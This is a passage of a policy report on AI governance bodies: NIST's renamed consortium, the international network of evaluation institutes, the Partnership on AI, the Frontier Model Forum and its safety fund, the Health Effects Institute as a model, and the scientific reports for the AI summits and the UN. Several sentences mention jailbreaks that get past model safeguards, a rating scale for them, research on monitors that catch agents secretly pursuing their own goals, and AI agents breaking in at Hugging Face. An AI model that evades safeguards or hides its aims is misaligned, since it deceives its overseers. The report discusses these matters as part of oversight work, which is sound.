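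FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in 2026 that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. This is slightly too harsh, because NIST did publish a summary of the Maryland meeting. But one summary in more than two years falls well short of the "open and transparent" work that the original call promised.

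### The renaming of the American institute

Donald Trump returned to office six weeks after the Maryland meeting. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) discussed whether his administration would gut the institute, but noted that Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that by April, Trump's order to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to affect government scientists and the outside organisations that worked with them.

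In June Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The Center would still test AI for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, but it would now also protect American companies from what the U.S. Department of Commerce called "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

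Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) argued that the government now put innovation, speed and competition ahead of long-term risk and public accountability. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported the view that the core mission would continue under a new name. The list of duties partly supports both views. A scientist who tested models for dangerous biological knowledge in 2024 could have the same job a year later. But her employer now also promotes the industry she tests, which gives a foreign regulator reason to be more careful about relying on her results.

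Britain had renamed its own institute in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". The British government, which had taken over seven months earlier from the one that founded the institute, said that the institute would no longer work on bias or the spread of disinformation. Both institutes survived a change of government, but each lost part of its original purpose within a year of that change.

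### What happened to the consortium

The consortium disappeared from public view for well over a year. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended using it to develop ways of measuring AI, but NIST did not act publicly until 29 May 2026. It then announced that the group would become the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. NIST listed six task groups, which would:

- draft standards for testing AI systems, to hand over to the private bodies that set standards
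- develop tools for a NIST programme that assesses AI's risks and effects
- find the main gaps in methods of evaluation
- work with an intelligence research agency on false information, leaks of sensitive data, faulty reasoning and attacks on language models
- write templates for documenting data, models and tests
- share methods for evaluating chemical and biological risks.

The consortium's purpose has changed since 2023, when NIST said it would find measurements to promote the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". NIST (2026) reused that sentence in its relaunch notice but changed the goal to promoting "the development and use of AI". Most of the task groups would still have fitted the original consortium, however. Red-teaming and synthetic content no longer have their own groups, but chemical and biological security does.

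It is unclear whether the consortium has met since. The May notice described the consortium's research as "ongoing". Two months later, NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which implies they had slowed or stopped. NIST also spoke of "restarting" the chemical and biological group, so that group must have stopped. No public record shows a meeting since August, but this is only weak evidence that none took place, because NIST publishes so little about the consortium.

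NIST has a reasonable defence of the new direction. It said it was carrying out a 2020 law, a presidential order and the Action Plan, and voters could fairly complain if an agency ignored the government they had elected. NIST also told applicants that it had chosen some subjects to suit "current domestic priorities" and that activities could change. An organisation deciding whether to commit a researcher for three years should therefore ask which projects would continue after the next election and, if it joins, keep its own copies of any results it is free to take away.

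The Academies' forums also suffered after 2025, but mainly because they lost money and staff. NIST's consortium was more exposed because the same administration controlled its host, its staff and the topics it covered. A forum with several sponsors outside the government could have kept discussing biological risks while NIST decided what it wanted.

### Rules for outside researchers

The relaunched consortium is open to foreign organisations but not to individuals. In its agreement with NIST, a member must name everyone who contributes, including people who help only informally or briefly. A new researcher cannot take part until the member and NIST have signed an amendment. These rules probably help NIST control who sees sensitive work, but they make it hard to bring in a specialist quickly. An independent researcher who finds a serious fault in a model has to join a member organisation before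 taking part.

Members also have much less freedom to talk about the consortium than they would under the Chatham House Rule. They may describe it publicly only in a paragraph NIST wrote, and they may repost NIST's announcements. Anyone who plans to publish something like an opinion article must send the draft to NIST for clearance.

In its set paragraph, NIST states that it does not evaluate commercial products through the consortium or endorse any of them. This suggests that the restriction is partly meant to stop companies from presenting membership as a seal of approval. But the rule also appears to cover criticism. If a task group dropped an important risk from its agenda, a member would apparently need NIST's permission to say so in a newspaper. NIST could ban only false endorsements and let members describe their own disagreements.

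### The international network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, about two weeks after Trump's election. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) described the members as technical organisations that would help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them.

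At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The government also argued that good testing builds public trust, which leads more people to use AI. It did not mention that the two best-known institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The change may have made it easier for the American government to stay in the network, though no official gave this as a reason.

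Britain became the Network's coordinator at the same time. Its institute also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, so other countries depend on it for both jobs. The announcement included no budget or separate staff for the Network. This arrangement is cheap and avoids setting up a new international body, but another change of priorities in London could leave the Network without a coordinator.

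The Network saves effort by meeting alongside scientific conferences. It met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, and in Seoul in 2026 alongside another. Companies and civil society groups joined the institutes in Seoul and could show officials what they were working on. However, only governments are members, and the institutes agree on the Network's guidance among themselves.

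| Choice | NIST consortium | International network |
|---|---|---|
| Convener | NIST, under the Commerce Department | Ten members, with Britain as coordinator since December 2025 |
| Members | More than 280 organisations; no individuals | Government institutes and offices; outsiders attend some events |
| Funding | Contributions in kind; no fee in the call for members | No budget in the 2025 announcement |
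| Staff | NIST employees | Members' own staff |
| Confidentiality | Members may describe it only in NIST's words | Public summaries of some meetings |
| Output | Draft standards, templates and test methods | Joint tests and guidance for evaluators |
| Follow-up | Task groups, due to restart in August 2026 | Later meetings; next guidance to focus on AI agents |

### Joint tests and shared methods

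Members of the Network also run tests together. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes an exercise that tested how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, with help from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. The United States is the only member not listed, though one absence does not show that it had lost interest.

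Languages are a sensible subject for a joint test. A model might refuse to explain how to commit a crime when asked in English but answer the same question in Swahili, and a tester who speaks only English would miss this. A small institute can contribute speakers and local knowledge even if it has few computers. The participants also wanted to develop a better shared method, so the exercise could be valuable whatever the models' scores were. An institute can also borrow experts from other public bodies, as Australia did with researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency.

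A shared method is necessary because small differences between tests can change the results. One institute might give a model one attempt at a task while another gives it ten. They might also disagree about whether a vague answer counts as a refusal. Both could publish honest scores, and a minister who compared them would still be misled about which model was safer.

The Network addressed this problem in its first guidance, *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, completed in July (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). The guidance covers how to define the purpose of a test, choose suitable questions, keep the settings and scoring comparable, and record what happened. It also covers capability elicitation, which means adjusting the instructions and tools until a model performs as well as it can. A tester who skips this step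 may conclude that a model cannot do something it could do with clearer instructions.

The guidance is for independent evaluators as well as governments. If they follow it, an official could more easily compare a non-profit's results with a company's. But it covers automated tests of language models, and the Network postponed much of the work on agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face happened in the same month. Singapore's institute has made a start by explaining how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions, not just the model inside it.

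### From a finding to an official decision

Public cases in which an institute tested a model and an official then acted on the result are hard to find. The Network's guidance is the best-documented example of research leading to an official product. Members discussed evaluation in San Diego in December 2025 and two months later published a list of practices they agreed on and questions they had not settled. UK AISI announced the list in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, and NIST did so in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Several institutes then wrote about the open questions, and the guidance was ready in July.

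Seven months is quick for ten governments, and it probably helped that the people who ran the tests also wrote the advice. But because this case began with evaluators comparing their methods and led to nonbinding recommendations, it does not show that a worrying test result can delay a release or change a law.

The consortium's record shows the government influencing the consortium. In its July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST what to do with the consortium, and ten months later NIST changed the consortium's scope to match. No comparable document shows the members' research changing the government's plans.

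Some important cases may be secret for good reasons. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should explain the purpose and methods of their tests as openly as possible but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. An institute could apply the same principle to an annual report on its influence, listing each warning it gave, the date, the department that received it and what the department did, but leaving out dangerous details. Legislators could then see whether having researchers inside the government was saving time, as its supporters expect.

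### Voluntary access to AI models

The institutes also depend on companies. The American Center relies on voluntary agreements with developers, so a company that expects a bad result can refuse a test or offer an older model. The U.S. Department of Commerce wants the Center to be the industry's main contact in the government and to help companies write voluntary standards, which fits the department's general opposition to regulation.

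A practical argument also supports voluntary access. Engineers may be more open about a weakness with testers who cannot fine their employer, and an institute can start work without waiting for a new law. But an institute that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason not to embarrass the company over the current one. Araujo and colleagues described the first institutes' relationship with industry as productively close, and noted critics' fear that it might affect the institutes' impartiality.

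The European Union's AI Office evaluates advanced models and belongs to the international network, but unlike the American Center, it also regulates the European AI market. Companies may therefore tell its staff less in informal conversations. But if a company stops cooperating, the Office can use its legal powers, while the American Center would have to ask another part of the government for help.

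## Forums paid for by the companies concerned

Governments pay the staff of the AI safety institutes, though the institutes need companies' permission to test models. Some other bodies that connect researchers with policymakers take much of their money from the companies they discuss. The Partnership on AI combines company money with charitable grants, and the Frontier Model Forum is funded by fees from six AI developers. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, was set up to take half of its core funding from vehicle makers and half from their regulator. It has the best record of producing results that both industry and its critics accept, mainly because its sponsors do not choose the studies.

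### The Partnership on AI

Technology companies including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016. They promised a board with equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate directors, and in January 2017 they named six directors from outside the founding companies. These included one from the American Civil Liberties Union, one from the MacArthur Foundation, and Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI, then a non-profit, and now runs Anthropic. An equal split stops the companies from outvoting the other directors, but the split depends on who counts as an outsider, which can change within a few years.

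The Partnership on AI received 53 per cent of its 2025 income from companies, 47 per cent from philanthropy and none from governments, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). It spent 79 per cent of its budget on research, programmes and policy work. Its roughly 140 partners include OpenAI, Google, Meta, universities, news organisations and charities, as well as the Future of Life Institute and South Korea's AI safety institute. Anthropic is not on the list of partners.

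The Partnership set up a Policy Steering Committee in 2023 to advise it on AI governance. Partnership on AI's *The AI Community Must Align on Safety* lists 19 members, whom the Partnership chose partly because they would disagree. They include employees of Microsoft, Apple, IBM and Mastercard, an OECD official, and the heads of several rights groups. Andrea Renda and Elham Tabassi, who help lead the Brookings forum, are also members. None of the 19 works for a national government, so the committee can tell the Partnership what companies and campaigners think of a policy but not whether a ministry could carry it out.

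Officials take part in the Partnership's events instead. The Partnership held its first Policy Forum in London on 24 and 25 October 2023, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Partners discussed new policies with officials from several countries, and the Partnership published, for public comment, draft safety guidance for companies that release foundation models, the large models behind products such as chatbots. In July 2026 it invited policymakers to an afternoon meeting in Geneva, alongside a United Nations conference on AI. These events give officials regular contact with the partners, but the officials attend as guests and have no role between meetings.

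There is little evidence that this work affects policy. The Partnership reports that NIST cited its study of how developers document their models. It also says it helped shape the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but in its annual report it does not identify any part of the code that came from its advice.

#### Why Access Now resigned

Access Now, an international digital rights group, left the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year as a member. The group had said in *Artificial intelligence*, the post announcing its membership, that ethical principles could only be a first step and that governments needed to add binding safeguards.

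In its resignation letter, Access Now said it had learned from the other members but saw a shrinking role for civil society. It made two main complaints:

- The Partnership had not changed the attitudes of its member companies or persuaded them to consult civil society systematically.
- The members disagreed so deeply that the Partnership's publications were of little use to a group with firm positions. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that allow mass surveillance, and did not expect the Partnership to support one.

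Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that changing industry practice took time, and that the Partnership had run programmes for only two years. As an example of progress, she cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection competition that the Partnership oversaw. She also believed its work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but would not say which ones. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact, and had chosen to inform the debate without taking a side.

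Lyons's request for patience was reasonable, but her examples did not answer the first complaint. A company can enter a competition without changing any product, and outsiders would need the companies' names to check the influence she described. In December 2020 the Partnership announced that she would leave, before she could show the results she expected over the following year.

More time would not have solved the problem raised in the second complaint. The Partnership's members included Amazon and Microsoft, which sold facial recognition, and the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had campaigned to ban it. The Partnership could still take positions, and it had opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial. But a group that includes both the sellers of a technology and its opponents is unlikely to agree to call for a ban. Organisations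 that want one are better off campaigning elsewhere and using the Partnership, if at all, to question companies.

Several rights groups seem to have reached a similar conclusion. VentureBeat named Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch as members in 2020, but none is on the Partnership's latest list. They may have left for other reasons, and the ACLU and many other campaigning groups have stayed. At its 2026 meeting the Partnership launched a public tracker where organisations can report their work on responsible AI, according to its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026). The tracker could provide the evidence Lyons lacked, as long as somebody other than the companies checks the entries.

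### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It works on the most severe risks of advanced AI, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An applicant must show that it can develop or deploy "frontier" models at scale, has a record of working on safety, and intends to contribute. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The requirement to develop or deploy such models excludes universities and nearly all charities.

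Each member company of the Frontier Model Forum appoints one director. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, at least four of whom work on policy or external affairs. When the companies launched the Forum, they promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to the Forum's *Our purpose*, but the annual report does not mention one. Outside experts join some of its working groups, including a regular one on biological risks, but they have no vote on the Forum's budget or priorities.

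The companies pay for the Forum through membership fees. These came to $2 million in the year to June 2024, according to a copy of its tax return published by Siviq. The return does not list each company's fee, but if the four founders paid equally, each paid $500,000. Income rose to $3 million the next year, again an average of $500,000 for each of the six members. An AI company can easily afford this, and the fees are more reliable than the one-year grants that support the Safe AI Forum.

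Chris Meserole, who had led work on AI at the Brookings Institution, became the Forum's executive director in October 2023. He was the only employee until March 2024. In its first financial year, the Forum spent about $1 million, a fifth of it on lawyers, and saved nearly as much.

#### What the companies share, and with whom

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Competitors who exchange information privately can break antitrust law, so legal protection matters. If one company discovers a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, it can now warn the others before criminals try it on their models. By February 2026 the members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved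 safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*.

Governments do not take part in this exchange. The founders had asked for secure ways to share information "among companies, governments and relevant stakeholders", but the agreement in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricted sharing to members. Almost a year later, the Forum planned to try including other AI companies first, and to set up further channels with governments "as needed". Companies may speak more freely without regulators present, but an official who relies on the Forum will learn about a weakness only if a company decides to report it separately or the Forum publishes it.

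In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that many AI developers had their own voluntary channels to the government, including to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also said that policymakers had known relatively little about how quickly AI's cyber capabilities were growing. He argued that the latest models should not have surprised anyone, because they followed a trend researchers had been measuring for nearly two years. His testimony is useful evidence for legislators, but it also suggests that the existing channels had not worked well, including those of the Forum, which was founded partly to inform governments.

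The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole said he would not argue for specific policies. He still advised legislators to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, and to clarify when information that companies volunteer might become public. Both suggestions may be sensible, but they also suit companies that prefer not to have a new regulator. Officials should treat the Forum as a well-informed representative of its members, even when its director is careful not to lobby.

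Its technical publications are easier to judge on their merits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a method for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is. Assessors score what it lets an attacker do, how many kinds of task it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. Two agencies could use the scores to compare reports that now describe the same jailbreak differently. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors give similar ratings, and has invited public comments until 21 December 2026. Outside assessors should take part in those tests because companies whose safeguards fail have a reason to prefer a lenient scale.

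### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023 the Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent research on AI safety. The philanthropists were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's annual report later put the fund at $12 million.

It has made two rounds of grants. The first gave $4 million to 12 recipients, who worked on biological risks, other dangerous capabilities and deception by AI systems. The second gave just over $5.2 million to 11 recipients, an average of about $475,000 each. They were chosen from more than 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The second group included:

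- Apollo Research, to build monitors that detect AI agents secretly pursuing their own goals
- FAR.AI, to measure the gap between models' safeguards and the people trying to defeat them
- Morgan State University, to compare how well people carry out cybersecurity tasks with and without AI
- SecureBio, to test whether agents can carry out tasks that would help someone cause harm on a large scale.

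The best-known result is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, many with photographs or microscope images, cover practical problems in virus experiments. A model that answers them well might help a trained scientist, but might also help somebody make a dangerous virus. Companies, regulators and academics can all use the test, so a government institute does not need to write its own questions from scratch. A second project, by the research company Nemesys Insights, produced about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats.

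The companies' control over the fund has grown since 2023. At first the Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran it independently. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum described the selection of the second group only as "a rigorous review process" and did not name the reviewers. The Forum now manages the remaining money, which it plans to spend on narrow projects that remove obstacles to further research.

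A body governed by six AI companies therefore manages grants to people who test those companies' models. Nothing suggests that a company has blocked a grant, and Apollo and FAR.AI often publish research on the weaknesses of leading models. But a researcher who hopes for another grant has a reason to avoid offending the companies. The Forum could reduce this problem by letting an independent committee decide and publishing its members' names, as the Health Effects Institute does.

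### How the Health Effects Institute keeps its sponsors at a distance

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle industry founded the Institute in 1980 because neither trusted research that the other had paid for. The manufacturers split their half of the core budget roughly in proportion to their US sales. A company can't buy more influence by giving extra, and the largest have no obvious excuse for leaving their rivals to pay.

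None of the board's members represents a sponsor. Its first chair, Archibald Cox, was the prosecutor whom President Richard Nixon had dismissed during the Watergate scandal, and he had a reputation for being hard to intimidate. The Partnership on AI, by contrast, reserves board seats for companies, and the Frontier Model Forum's board consists of company representatives.

The Institute also divides the scientific work between two committees. The Research Committee chooses the research questions, invites proposals and selects the scientists. The Review Committee, which has no part in choosing or supervising studies, examines the finished work and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. This means the people who chose a study don't have to publicly admit its failings themselves. The Institute publishes the commentary with the study, whatever the result.

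Sponsors still comment on the Institute's research plan every five years and attend an annual conference where its scientists present work in progress. An EPA official can say that a rule is due in three years and ask for results before then, and an engine maker can point out that a study is using outdated engines. These comments can influence what the Institute studies, but sponsors have no say over its findings. Unlike the Food Forum, which also brings a regulator together with companies, the Institute can pay for new research when its sponsors disagree about the facts.

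The Institute does not recommend regulations. This protects its reputation with both sponsors, but it leaves officials to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The Institute's publications in 2025 still described its core funding as balanced between the EPA and the motor vehicle industry, with other organisations paying for particular programmes. The EPA's share has become less secure, however. In July 2025 the agency announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, and its budget depends on Congress every year. If the EPA reduced its share, the companies would have to cut theirs or become the main sponsor, which would weaken the Institute's claim to be neutral.

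### The reanalysis of the Six Cities study

The Institute's most important test as a referee was over a study it had not funded. In *An Association between Air Pollution and Mortality in Six U.S. Cities* (1993), Dockery, Pope and colleagues followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risk factors, they found a death rate 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville in Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage in Wisconsin. Fine particles, small enough to reach deep into the lungs, had one of the strongest links with deaths. In 1995 a study of about 550,000 people recruited by the American Cancer Society found a similar but smaller effect.

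The EPA relied heavily on both studies when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups, which expected the limits to cost billions of dollars, demanded the original data. The Harvard scientists who led the Six Cities study refused because they had promised to keep the participants' medical details confidential. Critics then said the EPA was basing an expensive rule on evidence nobody could check.

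Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis. Both sides had reasons to accept it. The vehicle makers had worked with the institute for 17 years and paid half of its budget, so they could hardly claim it was working for the EPA. Harvard could share the records without releasing them to the public, and refusing would have made the scientists look as if they had something to hide. The scientists were also under pressure from Congress, which passed a law in 1998 to open up data from some federally funded research.

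The Institute appointed a panel of experts to have the study judged, instead of asking its own staff to do it. The panel held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. A separate group of reviewers assessed the team's work. The team published its results in July 2000 as *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society Study of Particulate Air Pollution and Mortality*.

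In the first of two stages, they compared a sample of the data with the original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the calculations. They found a few mistakes, including one that had left out about 1 per cent of the time for which the Six Cities scientists had followed people. After they corrected it, the estimated death rate was 28 per cent higher in the dirtiest city than in the cleanest, little different from the original 26 per cent.

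In the second stage, they tested whether other reasonable methods would give a different answer. They added factors that the original scientists had not considered, such as local income, climate and access to health care. The link between fine particles and deaths remained in most of these tests. But it was stronger among people with less education, and in the American Cancer Society data it weakened when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. The reanalysis confirmed the main finding, but it could not prove that particles caused the deaths, because it used the same people and much of the same pollution data.

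The results came too late for the 1997 decision. But President Bill Clinton had ordered another review of the science before the new limits took full effect, and the EPA used the reanalysis in that review. In 2006 the agency kept its annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre and nearly halved the daily one. It lowered the annual limit to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024, and by then many newer studies supported its case.

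The political argument continued after the reanalysis. A House committee subpoenaed the Harvard data in 2013, and the first Trump administration tried to limit the EPA's use of studies whose data were not public. In November 2025 the EPA asked a court to cancel its own 2024 limit. But after 2000 opponents found it much harder to claim that the Harvard scientists had made up or miscalculated the result. They had to argue instead about causes, costs and legal powers, which are questions for politicians and courts to settle.

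### What AI could copy

| Choice | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | A non-profit founded by technology companies | Six AI companies, through their directors | An independent board that both sponsors accept |
| Members | About 140 companies, universities and charities | AI developers only | No members; sponsors and scientists meet regularly |
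| Funding | 53% companies, 47% philanthropy in 2025 | Company fees, $3 million in its second year | Core funds split equally between the EPA and vehicle makers |
| Staff | Its own staff | A small staff under one director | A permanent scientific staff |
| Confidentiality | Partner-only events; contributors to position papers rarely named in 2020 | Private exchange between companies | Personal data protected, results published |
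| Output | Guidance and reports | Technical papers and research grants | Studies, each with an independent commentary |
| Follow-up | Regular partner meetings and a public tracker | Working groups | Annual conference and five-year research plans |

The separation between funding, choosing and judging research would be the easiest feature to copy. The AI Safety Fund could appoint one committee to choose its grants and another to publish comments on the results. This would not need a new law or much more money. Reviewers would sometimes have to leave out details that could help someone build a weapon, but they could still say whether a test was sound.

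Matching the companies' money would also be affordable. A government could equal the Frontier Model Forum's annual income with $3 million. A draft American bill would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The bill has opponents in both parties and may not pass, but a joint fund would cost a small fraction of what legislators are already considering.

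The American government has less legal power over AI companies than the EPA had over carmakers. Carmakers needed the Institute's research to meet a legal duty. The agreements under which five AI companies let the Center test their models are voluntary and have no legal basis, according to The Next Web. A company could leave a joint institute after an embarrassing result and keep selling its model. The European Union is better placed to be the public partner in such an institute because its AI Office has legal powers.

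Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that might eventually solve this problem. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that industry would pay for it and the federal government would oversee it. It would begin with voluntary reviews of new models and could later decide which models companies may sell. That power would give companies a strong reason to stay. But if they supplied all the money, they could threaten to withhold it, so the government should set the fee by law.

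The draft American bill would instead require each leading developer to hire a licensed auditor, much as companies hire accountants. An auditor that gets most of its income from one developer may hesitate to fail that developer. Under an arrangement closer to the Health Effects Institute's, developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent board would assign each developer an auditor.

Access to data is the hardest feature to reproduce. In the Six Cities dispute, industry wanted to check data held by Harvard scientists, but in AI the companies themselves usually hold the evidence that outsiders want to check. The Harvard scientists needed a trusted referee to protect their reputation, whereas a company can often avoid a dispute over an unflattering test result by keeping the result private.

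A reanalysis is still possible when a company has made a public claim. Suppose a developer says its new model gives a novice no useful help in making a biological weapon. A referee could sign a confidentiality agreement and receive the original test transcripts. As in the first stage of the Six Cities work, the referee would check a sample against the computer logs and repeat the scoring. In the second stage, the referee would try other reasonable methods, such as giving the model more attempts, better instructions or a different panel of judges. The referee could then publish whether the claim held up without printing dangerous answers.

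The work would have to be much faster than the Six Cities reanalysis, which took about three years, because a developer may replace its model within months. Transcripts are already digital, so a prepared team might finish in weeks. The team would need its contracts, computers and reviewers in place before the dispute began, and companies would have to agree in advance to keep the records. A government could, without new legislation, make this agreement a condition of buying a developer's AI systems.

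## Scientific reports written for regular government meetings: the AI summits and the United Nations

The Health Effects Institute pays for new studies on one subject, mainly for one regulator. Governments can also ask scientists to review existing research on a much broader subject, in time for a meeting that ministers already plan to attend. Two such reviews now cover AI. One is the International AI Safety Report, which comes out before the AI summits. The other is written by a United Nations panel of 40 experts for a new UN meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

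A written review gives all delegations at a political meeting, including those from countries with few AI experts, the same account of the evidence to start from. If the meeting takes place regularly, officials can also see what has changed since the last edition. The meeting also gives the scientists a deadline and an audience for their review.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988, shows how well scientific reports for governments can work. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, governments asked the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5 degrees Celsius of warming. It published the report in October 2018. A week later, British ministers asked their climate advisers whether to tighten the country's emissions target for 2050, and in 2019 Parliament raised it from an 80 per cent cut to net zero. Public protests and other pressures helped,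 but anyone can trace the steps from the governments' request to the law in the documents.

### The AI summits and the International AI Safety Report

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and Switzerland is due to host one in 2027. The series has no permanent staff, so each host chooses the subjects. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. France's AI Action Summit and India's AI Impact Summit gave more attention to investment and the spread of AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration at the French summit in Paris.

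The scientific report written for the summits has changed much less than the summits themselves. The countries at Bletchley asked for a shared review of the science, and the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, one of the conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, to lead it. The interim edition, the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit.

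Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition. Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a representative to Bengio's advisory panel, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. The writers send drafts to these advisers and to outside reviewers, including people from AI companies and civil society groups. But the independent experts who wrote the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had full discretion over its content.

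This is quicker than asking 30 governments to approve the text, but a government can more easily ignore a finding it never agreed to.

The report makes no policy recommendations. As with the Singapore Consensus, this probably makes it easier for people who disagree about regulation to work together. Bengio also signs statements calling for particular policies, such as those of the International Dialogues, and keeping such recommendations out of the report helps readers separate his views from the evidence. But without recommendations, ministers can cite the same page to support opposite policies.

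The experts finished writing the first full edition in early December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were much better than those of earlier systems, and Bengio had to add a note about them. He concluded that AI was changing too fast for one publication a year, so his team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025, the first mainly about new capabilities and the second about technical safeguards.

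### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a political meeting, the Global Dialogue, in resolution 79/325 in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel reviews existing research and writes an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The panel presents this report at the Dialogue, which lasts up to two days and includes governments, companies, academics and civil society. The Dialogue cannot make or enforce rules. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards.

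Neither body may deal with military AI, so governments that want a shared account of autonomous weapons will have to get it elsewhere. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, nevertheless told journalists that he hoped the panel would clarify how armies were using AI.

The United Nations recruited the panel's members through an open call in September and October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Guterres had to choose 40 for their expertise while balancing disciplines, regions and gender. He also had to give due consideration to governments' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The Assembly then appointed his whole list, 19 women and 21 men, for three years.

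Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from a government. The resolution does not mention pay. If members are unpaid, people whose university or company lets them do the work during office hours will find it easier to join the panel.

Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish them or explain when a member should withdraw from a discussion.

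#### The vote on the members

The Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 countries did not vote.

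The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", though the panel has two American members. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Russia's nominee, who it said helped run a leading state-owned bank. Britain welcomed the panel and urged its members to publish their procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

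#### Money and staff

The Assembly provided no new money. It asked Guterres to support the panel "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN would disclose. A journalist pointed out that the UN was already running out of cash, and Guterres replied in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding". By July the panel had four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry.

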